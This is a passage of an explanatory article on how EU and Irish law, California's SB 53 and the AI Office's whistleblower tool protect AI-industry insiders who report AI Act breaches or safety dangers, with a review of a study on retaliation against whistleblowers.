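The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. According to the European Commission, it is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A bank employee reporting her employer's misuse of a credit-scoring system would normally go to a national authority instead.

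The engineer can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask her questions without learning who she is. eucrim gives the deadlines:

- Seven working days to confirm receipt.
- Fourteen working days to say whether the AI Office is competent to handle the case.
- Three months to give feedback on what it has done, or six in exceptional cases.

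A company could still guess which employee filed an anonymous report. Under the European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus on AI, a provider facing a possible penalty has a right to see the AI Office's file. That right excludes the AI Office's confidential information, which should keep the employee's name from the provider. But if, for example, she reported unsecured servers that only four people knew about, the provider could work out from the evidence that the report might be hers.

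For the tool's first eight months, before Article 87 applied, confidentiality was the main safeguard against retaliation for people who reported AI Act breaches. The Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received, so it does not show whether insiders were willing to risk retaliation.

### If the danger breaks no rule

Now suppose the servers are secure, but the engineer believes the model could help someone build a weapon. Article 87 covers only infringements of the AI Act, but Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a serious danger that the company has ignored may well be an infringement. If the company has assessed the danger properly and she simply disagrees with its judgement, Article 87 does not help her.

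Irish law might protect her, because it separately covers any likely danger to an individual's health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule. She could take this concern to her employer or the Commissioner. A report to the AI Office would be riskier, because it would have to fall within the Directive's scope.

The reporting tool could mislead people about their legal protection, because it is open to some reports that the Directive does not cover. The AI Whistleblower Initiative quotes the tool's invitation to report possible violations as well as "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust".

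The EU's voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, from July 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks, not only about infringements. But these are examples of good practice, and the code does not give a dismissed employee a right to compensation.

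### If the company uses the model only internally

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether Article 87 covers internal use. The answer probably depends on what the company does with the model. Recital 97 of the AI Act suggests that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises the company's meetings would probably fall outside the Act, but one that runs part of a service the company sells might fall within it, even if no customer uses the model directly.

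The engineer may be protected despite this uncertainty, because she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is within scope, and her belief is hard to call unreasonable when specialists cannot settle the question. She would still be taking a risk, because a court might decide that the exclusion was clear in her case. In Ireland she could also rely on the health and safety ground, which does not depend on whether the company has released the model.

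### If she works in San Francisco

An American engineer at the same company, with an American contract, can probably send a report to the AI Office, but EU law is unlikely to protect her job. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive protects people whose professional relationship is governed by EU law. This includes people who work outside the EU under an EU employment contract and people who work in the EU under a foreign one. Citizenship makes no difference. Those who work outside the EU may find the protection harder to use, since they would need a court willing to apply EU law to a dismissal abroad.

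The location of the wrongdoing matters much less. Irish law covers wrongdoing anywhere in the world, so the Dublin engineer could report unsecured servers in California.

An engineer in San Francisco would look first to American law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the most advanced models if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule, a case Article 87 does not cover. But SB 53 protects far fewer people than the Directive, which covers contractors, job applicants and employees in any role.

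The AI Whistleblower Initiative adds that American insiders may qualify for protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

### If she tells an outside evaluator

The Directive protects only internal reports, reports to an authority and disclosures to the public. AI companies sometimes let outside organisations test their models, but the Directive would not protect a private message to one of these evaluators, even if the engineer trusted the evaluator more than her managers and its staff would understand the problem quickly.

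Irish law is more flexible. If the company's procedure lets staff raise concerns with the evaluator, doing so counts as reporting to the employer. Otherwise the engineer must meet the same conditions as for going to a journalist. She would usually need to have reported the problem already, or to show that the problem may pose an imminent danger or that an official report would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

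Her protection could therefore depend on whether she reports to the AI Office first. If she reports to the AI Office on Monday and speaks to the evaluator on Tuesday, the Irish text appears to protect both disclosures, but she may have no protection if she speaks only to the evaluator.

If she only wants an expert opinion, she has safer ways to get one. Koivula and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service run by Koch's organisation that lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The evaluator's staff can also report breaches they discover themselves, because the Directive covers people who work for a company's contractors.

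### If the rule does not apply yet

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, but some of the duties whose breach people might want to report do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

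The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 87. Its changes to the AI Act's timetable affect only the exceptions listed in the third paragraph of Article 113, and Article 87 follows the general date in the second paragraph.

Suppose the engineer moves to a company that sells a recruitment tool and finds that the company has falsified the tool's technical documentation. In December 2026 this would not breach the AI Act's documentation duty, because the duty starts to apply only a year later. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, but the company could reply that it still has time to correct the documents.

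The duty might never apply to that tool. The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company that sells the tool now and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt, and Article 87 would then not cover a report about the tool's documentation. The engineer would have to look for a breach of another law, such as data protection law.

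The model's release date could also affect the original example. A provider that put its general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the engineer should check that date before she describes the unsecured servers as a breach of Article 55.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to do this and systems that foreseeably do it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An employee who knows that her company skipped those precautions can now report it under Article 87.

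### Outside Ireland

A member state can make this extension in one sentence, as Ireland did, but other countries may not all have done so by late 2026. Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025 that member states had yet to bring the AI Act into their whistleblower laws, and they expected some to be late. They also cite a 2024 report in which the Commission found problems in several countries with the range of breaches covered and with protection against retaliation.

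An engineer in another member state should check whether its national law covers AI Act breaches before she reports one. If it does not, she may have to rely on the disputed argument that Article 87 binds her employer directly.

### How much is protection worth?

The best evidence on this comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including intelligence, energy and finance. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic sources to record 58 details about each case, such as the person's motives and what happened afterwards.

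Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. This is a range because the facts were unclear in some cases. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of them, and about half suffered career damage. At least 43% had feared retaliation before they came forward.

This supports the basic idea of Article 87, but it does not show that legal protection works. Beri and Baker did not compare people who had protection with people who did not. Their sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent or what would have changed their minds. Famous cases are also overrepresented, and retaliation may have helped make some of them famous. Almost three quarters of the cases took place in the United States.

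The study also found that at least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, a problem that a ban on retaliation cannot solve. The AI Office's deadlines for telling people what it has done may help a little, but it also needs enough staff to investigate. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

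Several of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations already exist in some form in the EU, including a ban on retaliation and a way to report anonymously. The main one missing is financial rewards, which the Directive does not require. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more because they give up lucrative careers.

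Beri and Baker's own cases provide only limited support for this proposal. Financial motives played a part in 27% of them, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral reasons. But only four of the 30 had used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of what rewards would achieve. Beri and Baker rely more on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record.

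If the Dublin engineer's report led to a fine of €15 million, a reward on the SEC's scale would be between €1.5 million and €4.5 million, whether or not she lost her job. Irish law does not reward her for reporting. It only lets her claim compensation for certain wrongs, such as retaliation or the unlawful disclosure of her identity.
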